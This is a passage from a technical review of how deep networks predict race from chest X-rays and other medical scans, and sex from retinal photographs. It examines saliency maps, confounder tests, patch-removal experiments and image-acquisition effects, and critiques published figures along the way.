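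$$d^2=d_1^2+d_2^2+\dots+d_9^2$$

The combined AUC for the nine patches in the table would be above 0.99. Networks given eight of the nine patches reached 0.91, and DenseNet-121 reached 0.94 on whole X-rays. A network may not combine the evidence perfectly, but a shortfall this large suggests that much of the information in one patch is also in the others.

With this much repetition, the removal test is almost useless for finding a cue. Suppose that race affected only the collarbones. A network trained without the left one would use the right one and lose almost no accuracy, just as it would if the information were spread over the entire image. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* warns that when accuracy survives the removal of a feature, the same information may be present in another. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) analyses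 a further problem, which comes from retraining. The new network can learn from features that the old one ignored, so its success does not mean that the old one made no use of the missing patch.

### Lungs, and everything except the lungs

In another test, software traced the lungs in 2,713 X-rays, and people discarded the bad tracings. The team then gave a network trained on whole images either the lungs alone or the image with the lungs removed. The network identified race much better from the images without lungs than from the lungs alone (see the earlier table). This suggests that most of the race information lies outside the lungs, in the bones and soft tissue.

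That reading needs care because the same thing happens with lung diseases. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks to detect five conditions, including pneumonia, on 93,203 Spanish chest X-rays. Networks trained on whole images did better on images without lungs than on lungs alone, where their AUC for pneumonia was close to chance. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so the lungs must contain information about it. New networks trained on lungs alone performed well, so the original ones had failed at least partly because isolated lungs on a black background looked very different from their training images.

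A network that scores 0.85 to 0.87 with the lungs removed and no retraining must already use information from the rest of the image. But removing the lungs leaves a hole that still shows their size and outline. Sourget and colleagues addressed this in a second version of their test by removing a whole rectangle around the lungs. The race experiment doesn't show how much of the 0.85 depended on the shape of the hole.

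### Saliency maps

Instead of removing parts of an image, researchers can ask which parts affected the network's answer most. A saliency map colours the image according to an estimate of this. Gichoya's team used a common method, Grad-CAM, which works from the last layer of the network that still has a spatial layout. The layer consists of many small grids, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates

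$$\text{map}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k a_k A_k\Big)$$

where *A<sub>k</sub>* is one of the grids and *a<sub>k</sub>* is the average amount by which the score for, say, "Black" rises when the values in that grid rise. The program then stretches the result over the X-ray. In DenseNet-121, a 224-pixel image leads to grids of 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels. A map that coarse cannot separate a rib from the lung behind it.

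Five radiologists examined maps for randomly chosen patients and found no structure that stood out consistently. The team then covered the highlighted region of each X-ray with a black rectangle and retested the original network. According to the published paper, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. *Reading Race* had called the decrease slight and given a figure above 0.86, although its table listed 0.88 for Asian patients and 0.79 for Black and White patients. A fall to 0.86 would suggest that the network hardly relied on the highlighted region. If the AUC fell as far as 0.67, the region could have been important, or the rectangle could have disrupted the network's predictions.

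Saliency maps are also hard to check when the label is race, because radiologists can't mark where race appears in an X-ray. For diseases, researchers can compare a map with the areas radiologists have marked. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) used a computer to draw a boundary around the chest and found that 96% to 99% of the area radiologists had marked as diseased lay inside it, depending on the dataset. A disease map that highlights the corner of the image is therefore plainly wrong.

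A scattered map may also reflect an image's overall brightness or texture rather than a trait spread through the body. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025), networks learned to identify which dataset a chest X-ray came from, and in some versions of the task the highlighted areas fell on various anatomical structures in no clear pattern. The paper concludes that brightness and texture were important cues. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes race prediction largely to non-biological cues. An overall difference in brightness or contrast would leave traces in every patch and in many frequency bands, so the localisation experiments cannot distinguish it from an anatomical feature repeated across the image.

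### A clearer answer from the heart

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the heart gave a much clearer result. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) used scans of 218 Black and 218 White volunteers from UK Biobank, matched for age and sex. A network told the two groups apart with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They then cropped the images to a box around the heart and trained new networks, which reached 55.4%. When they blurred the heart and left everything else unchanged, the accuracy was 91.3%.

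The Grad-CAM results were consistent with this. The strongest highlight fell on the heart in only 6% of the test images and on other parts of the body, such as the fat under the skin, in 42%. In 50% it fell on artefacts, which are false patterns that arise during the scan. Some of these artefacts are echoes of the skin and fat layers, repeated at regular intervals across the picture, so they may carry information about the body as well as provide a technical shortcut.

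The heart itself contains some race information, despite the 55.4% accuracy on cropped scans. When the team gave a network only experts' hand-drawn outlines of the heart's chambers and muscle, without the scans, it identified race correctly 74.2% of the time. Unlike the cropped scans, the outlines preserved the heart's position in the picture, which may have helped. A network trained on a few hundred people may also miss a weak signal in a scan that it would find in a simple drawing.

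Lee and colleagues favour body fat as the explanation. The Black volunteers had a slightly higher average body-mass index (BMI, weight relative to height), 28.6 against 26.9. When the team matched the groups for BMI as well as age, accuracy fell to 55.4%, which would mean that the network had been detecting little else. This is hard to believe, because BMI varied so much within each group that a classifier using BMI alone would be right only about 57% of the time, so the difference in BMI could not have produced the original 95.9%. The 55.4% is also identical to the figure for the cropped images. The date of the scan may also have had an influence, because the White volunteers were scanned earlier on average. The researchers matched the groups for scan year and repeated their tests of software that outlines the heart, but they do not report repeating the race prediction.

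The location of the signal in heart MRI is better established than its cause, because blurring the heart reduced the networks' performance so little. That location may also help explain why no such region was found in chest X-rays. A heart MRI shows a slice through the chest, with skin and fat in a band around the edge that cropping removes. In a frontal X-ray, the shadows of skin, fat and muscle lie over the lungs, the heart and nearly everything else. A difference in those layers would therefore be spread across most of an X-ray instead of confined to one area, as it would be in an MRI slice.

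Nobody has shown that the X-ray networks use body fat or muscle, and Gichoya's team found that BMI alone barely predicts race. But two people with the same BMI can carry their fat in different places. Networks also predict race from chest CT, with an AUC of 0.96, and the team found that slices from the top, middle and bottom of the chest worked about equally well, as they would if the signal lay in tissue that surrounds the whole trunk. Because CT separates the layers as MRI does, researchers could test the idea by erasing everything outside the ribcage from each slice, training a new network on what remains, and seeing whether it can still predict race.

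## Patient characteristics as an explanation of race prediction

Body fat, age, sex, illness and other ordinary characteristics can differ on average between racial groups and also change how an X-ray looks. A network that detected a mixture of them could predict race without finding a new biological signal. Gichoya and colleagues tested this explanation and rejected it. Their tests rule out its simplest versions but are weaker evidence against a mixture of many small differences.

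### Testing a suspected characteristic

In a confounder-only test, researchers give a simple statistical model only a recorded characteristic, such as each patient's BMI, and measure how well it predicts race. A network that detected only BMI in the images could not predict race better than the best possible model given the BMI itself. If BMI alone gives an AUC of 0.55, it can't explain an AUC of 0.97 from X-rays.

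A stratified test leaves the images unchanged and groups patients by a characteristic, such as BMI. Among patients with nearly the same BMI, BMI hardly helps to predict race, so a network that still predicts race well must be using other information. The network may still use BMI when BMI varies, but it can predict race well without it.

The table includes both kinds of test. The figures within groups of BMI, breast density, age and sex come from the preprint by Banerjee and colleagues, and the rest come from the published paper.

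| Characteristic | AUC from records alone | AUC from images within groups |
|---|---|---|
| BMI | 0.55 | 0.89–0.99 |
| 14 disease labels | 0.52–0.61 | 0.91–0.95 (patients with no finding) |
| Breast density | 0.54 | 0.76–0.84 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | |
| Age | | 0.85–0.96 |
| Sex | | 0.91–0.95 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 | |

Predictions of race from the records were always far worse than predictions from the images, and the networks generally did about as well within groups as overall. The 0.85 is for Asian patients aged 20 or under, who supplied only 20 test images. The figures for breast density come from mammograms, where the network's overall AUC was only 0.81.

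The BMI model compared only Black and White patients, but BMI better distinguishes Asian patients from either group. In the MIMIC-CXR sample, 9% of the Asian test cases were obese, against 35% of the White and 41% of the Black ones. Obesity status alone would separate Asian from White patients with an AUC of about 0.63. The stratified test did include Asian patients, and the AUC for them was at least 0.91 in every BMI group.

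The team also used the age groups to test a social explanation. If networks were detecting the accumulated effects of discrimination and poverty on health, race should be easier to predict in older patients. For Black patients the AUC was 0.95 in the youngest group, 0.91 between 20 and 40, and 0.93 above 80. It did not rise steadily with age, which counts against the explanation that networks detect damage built up during adulthood. Harm in childhood, such as poor nutrition while the lungs are growing, remains a possible explanation because its effects would already be present at 20.

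### Illness

Disease is a more plausible explanation than BMI, because chest X-rays are taken to reveal it. The team tried to predict race from the 14 labels attached to each X-ray, using three kinds of statistical model, and the best AUC was 0.61, for identifying Black patients in MIMIC-CXR. They also trained and tested a network only on X-rays labelled as having no finding. Its AUC was 0.91 for Asian, 0.95 for Black and 0.94 for White patients, compared with 0.94, 0.94 and 0.93 on all the X-rays. The two sets of figures are swapped in the preprint, but the difference is small either way.

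When the team trained a network on a dataset with an equal distribution of disease, however, the AUC for Black patients was only 0.75. The published paper lists this figure in a table but does not discuss it. Balancing a dataset often means discarding images, and a smaller training set lowers accuracy by itself. That seems the more likely explanation, since accuracy held up among patients with no finding. Still, a drop this large casts some doubt on the paper's unqualified statement that race detection is "not due to proxies".

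The labels in the no-finding test also come from radiologists' reports, so a patient with "no finding" can still have a slightly enlarged heart or old scarring that the radiologist didn't think worth mentioning. The labels record only whether a finding is present, while a network can also use its size.

### What BMI leaves out

BMI is similarly crude, because it does not distinguish fat from muscle or a long trunk from long legs. An X-ray shows much more of a person's build. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues trained a network to identify patients with a BMI of 30 or more, with an AUC of 0.91. They think the network used the body fat visible on the X-ray.

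How much could a crude measurement hide? Suppose the racial groups differ in some bodily cue, and differ in BMI only because BMI partly tracks that cue. If the correlation between the two within each group is *r*, then

$$d_{\text{BMI}} = r \times d_{\text{cue}}$$

where each *d* is the gap between the group averages, in standard deviations. With bell-shaped distributions of equal width, an AUC of 0.55 means a gap of 0.18, and an AUC of 0.97 means a gap of 2.66. The correlation would then have to be about 0.07.

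BMI tracks overall fatness far better than that, so overall fatness cannot be the main cue. The calculation does not rule out differences in build between people of the same BMI as a cue. The stratified test did not rule them out either, because patients grouped by BMI still differ in build.

### Clipping the bones

Bone density was another possible explanation. Gichoya's team cites evidence that Black patients have denser bones on average than White patients, and denser bone looks brighter on an X-ray. To remove this information, the team reduced every pixel above 60% brightness to 60% and trained new networks on the resulting images. The AUC for Black patients was 0.96 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.94 in CheXpert. The same network design had scored 0.94 on unaltered MIMIC-CXR images, so clipping did not reduce the AUC in that dataset. The average pixel values of different tissues predicted race no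 better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50.

The networks do not need the brightest tones, but clipping does not remove the bones. It removes only differences in brightness above the ceiling, here 60%. Suppose a rib has a brightness of 80% and the lung beside it 30%. Clipping lowers the rib to 60% and leaves the lung at 30%, so the rib's outline stays sharp. A thinner rib at 50% keeps its original brightness and any information this carries about its density. The team acknowledges that it could not check how much bone remained in the images. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the networks using bone density to predict race, and no evidence against their using bone shape.

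### Adding weak cues together

Many weak characteristics might together explain race prediction, even if no single one does. In the best test of this, on the Emory X-rays, statistical models that used each patient's age, sex, diseases and body build reached an AUC of only 0.65, while networks trained on the images scored above 0.95. But hospital records contain only a few of the characteristics that an image could reveal, which leaves open how many weak cues a network would need.

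Take cues that each have an AUC of 0.61, like the disease labels. If the cues are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, their squared gaps add up, as they did for the patches of the X-ray. A cue with an AUC of 0.61 has a gap of 0.395 standard deviations, or 0.156 when squared. An AUC of 0.97 needs a gap of 2.66, or 7.07 when squared. The number of cues required is

$$k=\frac{d_{0.97}^2}{d_{0.61}^2}=\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.97)}{\Phi^{-1}(0.61)}\right)^2=\left(\frac{1.881}{0.279}\right)^2\approx 45$$

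where Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a share of the bell curve back into a number of standard deviations. So about 45 independent cues, each hardly better than a guess, could produce the accuracy that surprised radiologists. Stronger cues would shorten the list considerably. Four independent cues with an AUC of 0.85 would be more than enough.

Real cues aren't independent, though. Older patients have more heart disease and thinner bones, and heavier patients have more diabetes, so a network that already knows a patient's age learns less from the state of the heart. *Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested Data* gives the general formula for the best weighted sum of correlated measurements. If all *k* cues have the same gap *d*<sub>1</sub> and every pair has the same correlation *ρ*, it reduces to

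$$d^2=\frac{k\,d_1^2}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of just 0.1 between them, the 45 cues would reach an AUC of 0.79 instead of 0.97, and even an unlimited number of cues would not exceed 0.81. Correlation can also increase accuracy when two cues tend to move in opposite directions within each group. In a two-predictor example from *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*, the AUC is 0.770 at a correlation of 0.2 and 0.795 at −0.1.

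A mixture of ordinary patient characteristics could still explain race prediction, but it would need many nearly unrelated cues, or a few fairly strong ones that nobody has recorded. Gichoya's team accepts that a combination of features could be partly responsible.

Medical data can contain weak cues that a short list of recorded factors misses. In *Bias in vital signs*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) tried to predict race from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen in American intensive-care patients. They matched 844 Black and 844 White patients on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. The typical readings were very close, with a median heart rate of 87 in Black patients and 84 in White patients. A flexible statistical model still told the groups apart with an AUC of 0.74. When patients were matched on exact age instead of within five years, the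 AUC was 0.78.

The most informative measurement came from the clip-on oxygen sensor, whose readings skin colour can affect. When oxygen readings from an arterial line replaced the sensor's, in a model that left out blood pressure, the AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.60. Matching patients on diagnosis could not have removed this cue, because it came from the sensor.

The choice of model also mattered. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, had an AUC of 0.61 on the full set of readings but 0.73 on a smaller set without blood pressure. A low AUC from a confounder-only test is therefore only a lower bound on how well the records can predict race.

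### Race prediction from heart ultrasound

Race prediction was much weaker from heart ultrasound than from X-rays, and Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) attributed most of it to confounding in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*. They trained networks on short videos of the beating heart from Stanford (one video for each of 99,909 patients) and Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles (433,469 videos of 30,762 patients). The table's race column gives the range of AUCs for identifying Asian, Black and White patients.

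| Trained on | Tested on | Sex (AUC) | Age (average error) | Race (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Stanford | 0.93 | 7.4 years | 0.71–0.74 |
| Stanford | Cedars-Sinai | 0.85 | 9.3 years | 0.63–0.71 |
| Cedars-Sinai, one view of the heart | Cedars-Sinai | 0.84 | 9.7 years | 0.54–0.60 |
| Cedars-Sinai, four views combined | Cedars-Sinai | 0.93 | 7.8 years | 0.60–0.72 |

The paper's abstract gives an error of 9.1 years instead of 9.3 for the external test of age. Guessing the average age for everyone would be off by about 13 or 14 years if ages follow a bell curve, so the networks learned something about age. They predicted sex well and race poorly. Duffy and colleagues note that the heart is known to change with age and differ between the sexes, while its standard ultrasound measurements hardly vary by race.

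The team then built training sets of constant size in which they varied how strongly race was linked to sex. At 50%, men made up half of both the White and the non-White patients. At 80%, the White patients were 80% men and the non-White patients were 80% women. At 100%, all White patients were men and all non-White patients were women. The team did the same with age, divided at 65.

As the link grew stronger, the AUC for race rose from 0.53 to as high as 0.85, about the same as the networks' AUC for sex or age. The test patients must have had the same skew, because a network that only detects sex cannot predict race in a group where sex and race are unrelated. In the reverse experiment, the team varied the racial mix while training networks to predict sex or age. The AUC stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 for sex and between 0.80 and 0.84 for age.

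This shows that a confounder can produce convincing race prediction where there was almost none. It doesn't show that sex or age did this in the original data, where they were only weakly linked to race. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5% of the White patients and 54.1% of the Black patients were men. A network that detected sex perfectly and predicted race from sex alone would get an AUC of only 0.52. When the team matched the groups for sex, the AUC for identifying White patients fell only slightly, from 0.59 to 0.57.

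Illness may explain more. At Cedars-Sinai, for example, chronic kidney disease affected 41% of the Black patients and 25% of the White patients. Duffy and colleagues predicted race from 17 entries in the medical records, mostly heart and vascular diseases, and got an AUC of 0.62. The model also used each patient's age and sex, according to their methods section. That AUC is close to the network's 0.59 from one view of the heart, so the team suspects that the network was detecting illness. But with the four views combined, the network reached 0.71 for White patients, well above the result from the records, and the team did not retest it on patients matched for disease. The team's conclusion that race prediction "could be mostly attributable" to the make-up of the training data is plausible for the weakest networks but unproven for the better ones.

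The same explanation works less well for chest X-rays. In the MIMIC-CXR test data, 61% of the images of Black patients and 45% of the images of White patients were of women. Telling these two groups apart by sex alone would give an AUC of 0.58. Banerjee and colleagues trained and tested networks on women alone, which reached an AUC of 0.95, and on men alone, which reached 0.91 to 0.94.

The difference between ultrasound and X-rays probably has more to do with what each image shows. A heart ultrasound shows a narrow wedge of the chest, mostly heart, with little of the skeleton or the tissue around the trunk. The weak ultrasound result fits the MRI study by Lee and colleagues, in which cropping the scans to the heart removed nearly all of a network's ability to predict race. If the information lies mainly in the body wall, that would explain why networks do well on X-rays and poorly on heart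 ultrasound. Low resolution does not explain the difference, because although the ultrasound videos measured only 112 × 112 pixels, X-rays shrunk to 80 × 80 still gave an AUC of 0.90 or more.

### The low result from Michigan

Jabbour et al.'s chest X-ray network recognised Black patients with an AUC of only 0.66, and the team suspected that even this result came from other patient characteristics. In the same patients, age alone predicted race almost as well, with an AUC of 0.61, while sex reached 0.55 and BMI 0.52.

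Gichoya and colleagues suspected that adjusting only the network's final layers had lowered its accuracy, but they may have misread *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, which describes adjusting only the last layer for models that diagnose heart failure. For the model that predicted race, the paper reports only that training started from a network already trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Gichoya's team also pointed out that the Michigan researchers had not tried to predict race in those datasets, but the versions those researchers had used came without race labels.

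The size of the study is a better explanation. Only 9% of its 1,296 patients were Black. After setting aside patients for testing and tuning, the team had roughly 75 Black patients for training, compared with more than 5,000 in MIMIC-CXR. The test set contained only about 23, which is why the margin of error was so wide. Even its upper limit of 0.79 is far below the results from the large collections, so chance in the selection of test patients cannot explain the whole gap.

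The Michigan team's own results for age support this explanation. Networks trained to distinguish patients older than about 60 from younger ones reached an AUC of 0.95 in CheXpert and 0.90 in MIMIC-CXR but only 0.72 in the small Michigan group, although age clearly shows on an X-ray. Sex and high BMI were still easy to predict in the Michigan group, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.91, perhaps because breast tissue and body fat are so visible. Race, like age, may take many examples to learn. However, the Michigan patients all had acute respiratory failure, and severe illness could also have obscured subtler cues.

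Researchers could separate these two explanations by training networks on random samples of about 830 MIMIC-CXR patients, 9% of them Black. If the AUC for race fell to around 0.66, the size of the Michigan study would be enough to explain its result. If it stayed above 0.9, something about the Michigan patients or their X-rays must have made race harder to predict.

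## Image acquisition as a source of race information

A network could also predict race from the way staff take and process X-rays, if the equipment, settings, positioning or software differ between racial groups. These differences can arise even at a hospital where nobody takes race into account.

### How imaging comes to differ by race

Technicians once deliberately varied X-ray doses by race. According to *Race Correction and the X-Ray Machine* (Bavli and Jones, 2022), a New York official acknowledged in 1968 that technicians routinely gave Black patients higher doses than White patients, in line with manufacturers' guidelines. A federal agency advised against the practice that June, according to AuntMinnie's *Black people historically received higher radiation doses*.

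Differences today are more likely to be side effects of other decisions. Suppose Black patients at a hospital more often arrive through the emergency department, while White patients more often come by appointment to an outpatient department. The two departments may have different machines, as two departments at Mount Sinai did. Emergency patients are also sicker on average, so staff X-ray more of them in bed, where it is harder to position a patient well. The images would then differ by race even though nobody treated patients differently because of their race.

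A change of view often brings other changes with it. At a hospital described in *Serum LDH*, a study of children with Covid-19, staff took AP images with a Shimadzu machine 100 cm from the detector and PA images with a Philips machine at 180 cm. The distance matters because X-rays spread out from a point, so the shadow of an organ is larger than the organ itself:

$$\text{magnification}=\frac{D}{D-x}$$

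Here *D* is the distance from the X-ray source to the detector, and *x* is the distance from the organ to the detector. The heart is towards the front of the chest, so it is further from the detector in an AP image, where the detector is behind the patient's back. If *x* is 15 cm in the AP image and 8 cm in the PA image, the magnifications are 1.18 and 1.05, and the same heart looks about 12% wider in the AP image. A network could therefore detect the view from the proportions of the chest.

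Machines also differ in their response function, which determines how bright a pixel becomes for a given amount of radiation. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, a network that detected Covid-19 worked at another hospital only when the machines at both hospitals had the same type of response function.

Some acquisition signals depend partly on the body. Many machines stop the exposure automatically once enough X-rays have reached the detector, so a heavier patient gets a longer exposure. If a network detected traces of that longer exposure, they would reflect both the equipment and the patient's build.

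### How much one cue can reveal

If 70% of patients in one group and 40% in another have bedside images, a model that detects only whether an image was taken at the bedside can distinguish the groups with an AUC of 0.65. The AUC is the share of random pairs, with one patient from each group, that the model ranks correctly, counting ties as half. In 42% of pairs (0.7 × 0.6), only the patient from the first group has a bedside image, and the model ranks the pair correctly. In 12% (0.3 × 0.4), only the patient from the second group has one, and the model ranks the pair wrongly. The remaining 46% are ties, so the AUC is 0.42 + 0.23 = 0.65.

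A gap of 30 percentage points would be large for a single hospital, but it would give the model an AUC of only 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the view alone to give an AUC of 0.97, the shares would have to differ by 94 points, for example 97% and 3%.

Several acquisition cues could add up, as patient characteristics can. By the same calculation as before, about 24 independent cues, each with an AUC of 0.65, would be enough to reach an AUC of 0.97. But acquisition cues are often far from independent. At the hospital in *Serum LDH*, each view goes with one distance and one manufacturer, so the three cues together predict a patient's race no better than the view alone.

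### Race from grey values alone

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) tested how much race information remains in an X-ray when the positions of its pixels are removed. They used 298,827 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and from university hospitals in Indiana, Georgia (Emory) and Minnesota. For each image, they counted the pixels at each of 256 levels of grey, dropped the count for pure black, and turned the rest into percentages. Their models received only these 255 numbers, which would be the same if the pixels were rearranged at random, so they could not use the shape of a rib or the position of the heart.

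The team did not even out brightness or contrast between images, so the pixel counts reflected exposure and processing as well as the amounts of bone, air and soft tissue. On average, images of Black patients had more pixels in a dark range that the team associates with background, skin, muscle and parts of the lungs, and fewer in a bright range that it associates with bone and some organs. The shadows in an X-ray overlap, so no level of grey belongs to one tissue. Different processing could also shift the counts in the same way.

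The table gives the AUCs for the team's best models based on decision trees, which sort images through a series of yes-or-no questions about the counts. The share of Black patients is the share of images that come from Black patients.

| Source of images | Black patients | Black vs White | Black vs everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 36% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Emory | 41% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Minnesota | 32% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
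| MIMIC-CXR | 18% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| All except MIMIC-CXR | 40% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| All | 25% | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The paper's main result is the 0.77 in the bottom row. It is higher than the result from any single source, which suggests that pooling itself helped the model, possibly by letting it recognise the hospital. About 55% of the images of Black patients came from the three university centres, against 28% of the images of everyone else. Predicting race only from whether an image came from MIMIC-CXR would give an AUC of about 0.63. Without MIMIC-CXR, the remaining centres have similar shares of Black patients, so predicting race from the centre alone would give an AUC of only 0.52, and the pooled result falls to 0.66.

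Grey values can reveal where an image comes from. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, a network was used to identify which of four chest X-ray collections, including MIMIC-CXR, an image belonged to. Even after the researchers gave all the images the same average brightness and contrast and shuffled all the pixels, the network scored 63 out of 100, where guessing would score about 25. Burns's team left brightness and contrast unchanged, which should make a hospital easier to recognise.

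However, recognising the hospital does not seem enough to explain the pooled AUC of 0.77. MIMIC-CXR and Emory supplied 94% of the images, and their separate AUCs were 0.60 and 0.69. If the hospital cue adds to these as an independent cue, the pooled AUC should be between about 0.66 and 0.72.

The tree model's AUC of 0.77 may be a mistake. The paper reports an accuracy of 68.5% for the same model, but labelling every patient "not Black" would be right for 75% of the images. A badly placed cut-off could explain the low accuracy, but the two figures may also have been swapped. The team's neural network had an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 0.684 on the same task, and swapping the tree model's figures would give it almost the same results, an accuracy of 77.2% and an AUC of 0.685. That AUC would also fit the calculation above. The abstract and the text both give the higher AUC, so the error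 is not certain, but the results from single sources are safer to rely on. They show that grey values carry some race information, but far less than whole images do.

### Holding the machine constant

Burns and colleagues also ran tests on 72,188 Emory images from a single model of scanner, the Carestream DRX-Revolution, a mobile machine that staff wheel to the patient. Using only this model should also have removed most of the difference between bedside and standing images. In some tests the team fixed the voltage, which affects how easily the X-rays pass through the body. In others it limited the exposure, the current multiplied by its duration, to between 1 and 4 milliampere-seconds. The table gives the AUCs of neural networks that distinguished Black patients from everyone else.

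| Also held constant | Images | Grey-value counts | Full images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72,188 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Voltage | 26,925 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Exposure | 70,410 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Voltage and exposure | 26,387 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The column for full images is the best evidence against acquisition as the main explanation. The networks' accuracy did not drop at all when differences between scanner models or voltages disappeared, as it should have if the networks had relied mostly on those differences.

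The exposure test is much weaker. According to the table, its limit excluded fewer than 3% of the images and allowed the highest exposure to be four times the lowest. The methods section gives different image counts and a voltage of 125 kilovolts instead of the 120 in the tables, so it is unclear which images the team used.

The results for grey-value counts are too unstable to show the effect of any one setting. One set of images gave an AUC of 0.40, which is worse than guessing. If the table is right, the set with only the voltage fixed contains nearly the same images, yet its AUC was 0.75. The team trained each network only once per dataset, so one training run may have gone wrong. The paper concludes that fixing the voltage improved race prediction, but the improvement could also be due to chance in training.

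Burns and colleagues got more believable figures from a stricter test. They kept the scanner model, voltage and exposure range constant and included only male inpatients aged 60 to 80, which left 5,718 images. Grey-value counts still distinguished Black patients from everyone else, with an AUC of 0.65 for decision trees and 0.67 for a neural network. Some of the race information in the counts therefore probably comes from something other than scanner model, voltage, age or sex. The team suggests body build, which changes how much of the image is soft tissue.

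### One hospital, one process?

Gichoya and colleagues had earlier tried to rule out image acquisition by training networks on Emory chest X-rays and mammograms from a single type of equipment and a single hospital location. They report that the networks could still predict race, although the paper's main text gives no figures. This agrees with the full-image results from Burns and colleagues.

They also used CheXphoto, a collection of photographed CheXpert X-rays. The networks' accuracy fell but remained better than chance. A photograph adds glare and blur, which should hide faint traces such as a detector's noise pattern, so the networks apparently did not depend entirely on those. But a photograph preserves the effects of how staff took the X-ray, such as a heart that looks wide because the machine was close to the bed.

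The team's other argument relies on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert each coming from a single hospital. Gichoya and colleagues write that staff imaged all the patients in the same locations and with the same processes, "presumably independently of race". Banerjee and colleagues made the same claim in the preprint, without "presumably". The team did not test the claim in either version.

The assumption is doubtful because a single hospital takes X-rays in several ways. MIMIC-CXR mixes standing and portable examinations, and CheXpert mixes inpatients and outpatients. Sicker patients tend to get AP images. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* analysed 112,104 chest X-rays from the NIH, 40% of them AP. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds that an image showed consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) were 3.3 times as high for AP as for PA images.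 If patients from one racial group are more seriously ill when they reach the hospital, they will probably have more AP images.

Imaging decisions can also differ by race more directly. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Emergency Department Diagnostic Imaging* covers more than 13 million visits to 44 American children's hospitals. Black and Hispanic children were less likely than White children to have any imaging. This is a reason not to assume that imaging is independent of race, though it doesn't show that technicians position or expose children differently by race.

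*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites Lotter (2024) for the finding that technical parameters such as the view are major contributors to a network's ability to detect race. This is consistent with the 0.99 from a single type of mobile scanner, because a network may use the view when it helps and still predict race very well from other cues when every image has the same view.

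### How much acquisition could explain

Image acquisition alone is unlikely to explain near-perfect race prediction. Scanner model and voltage are not necessary for it, and the view by itself would be a weak cue unless racial groups differed enormously in how often each view was used. Patients having a chest CT lie on a table inside the scanner, so CT has no equivalent of the choice between a standing and a bedside X-ray. Networks still predicted race well from CT, even in outside collections.

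Acquisition could still explain part of the accuracy, especially within one dataset, where the AUCs were usually a little higher than at other hospitals. Researchers have hardly tested how position and processing affect race prediction. These may matter, because images taken from the same view still differ in many other ways. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, used only PA images, and their network still identified which of four datasets an image came from almost perfectly. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, a network scored 89 when given only the outlines of organs and bones. Those outlines depend on how staff position the patient and frame the image, but also on who the patients are.

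Differences between datasets are hard to interpret because hospitals have different patients as well as different machines. A more direct test would compare images of the same person. This would require no new X-rays, since many people in MIMIC-CXR already have several. Researchers could find patients who had a standing and a bedside image within a few days and run a race-prediction network on both. If the score changed consistently with the view, the network would be responding to the view or to something that changes with it, such as the patient's posture or a sudden illness. If the score stayed the same, it would have to come from something both images share, such as the patient's build or the hospital's processing software.

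## Sex in retinal photographs

Clinics have little reason to photograph men's and women's eyes differently, so equipment is a less likely explanation for sex prediction from the retina than for race prediction from X-rays. The research began with a study by Poplin and colleagues, released in 2017 and published in a journal in 2018. Networks could tell men's retinas from women's almost perfectly, but ophthalmologists could not say how, and this is still unexplained. Later teams have repeated the result and tested it more closely, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

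Poplin's team trained ten copies of a standard network design, Inception-v3, on 1.78 million photographs of 284,335 people and averaged their predictions. The AUC for sex was 0.97 in both UK Biobank and EyePACS, although the two differ in ethnic mix and the EyePACS clinics used several makes of camera.

The study's other predictions help to rule out some explanations of how the networks predicted sex. Apart from sex, only age was easy to predict. The networks accounted for only 13% of the variation in BMI and 36% in systolic blood pressure, and they identified smokers with an AUC of 0.71. Because they could barely estimate BMI, they can't have relied on it to predict sex almost perfectly.

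### What the attention maps showed

To see which parts of the retina mattered, Poplin's team trained separate, smaller networks with soft attention, which gives each part of the image a weight that sets how much it contributes to the prediction. The weights can be drawn as a map. Three ophthalmologists examined 100 maps for each trait without knowing which trait a map was for. The table gives the share of maps in which they agreed that a feature was highlighted.

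| Predicted trait | Blood vessels | Optic disc | Nonspecific areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 71% | 78% | 50% |
| Age | 95% | 33% | 38% |
| Smoking | 91% | 25% | 38% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 98% | 14% | 54% |
| BMI | 1% | 6% | 99% |

Sex was the only trait for which most maps highlighted the optic disc. The maps show only location, so the cue could be the disc's size, shape or colour, or the angles of the vessels, which all converge there. The maps also came from less powerful networks than those that reached 0.97, and the more powerful networks may have used other cues as well.

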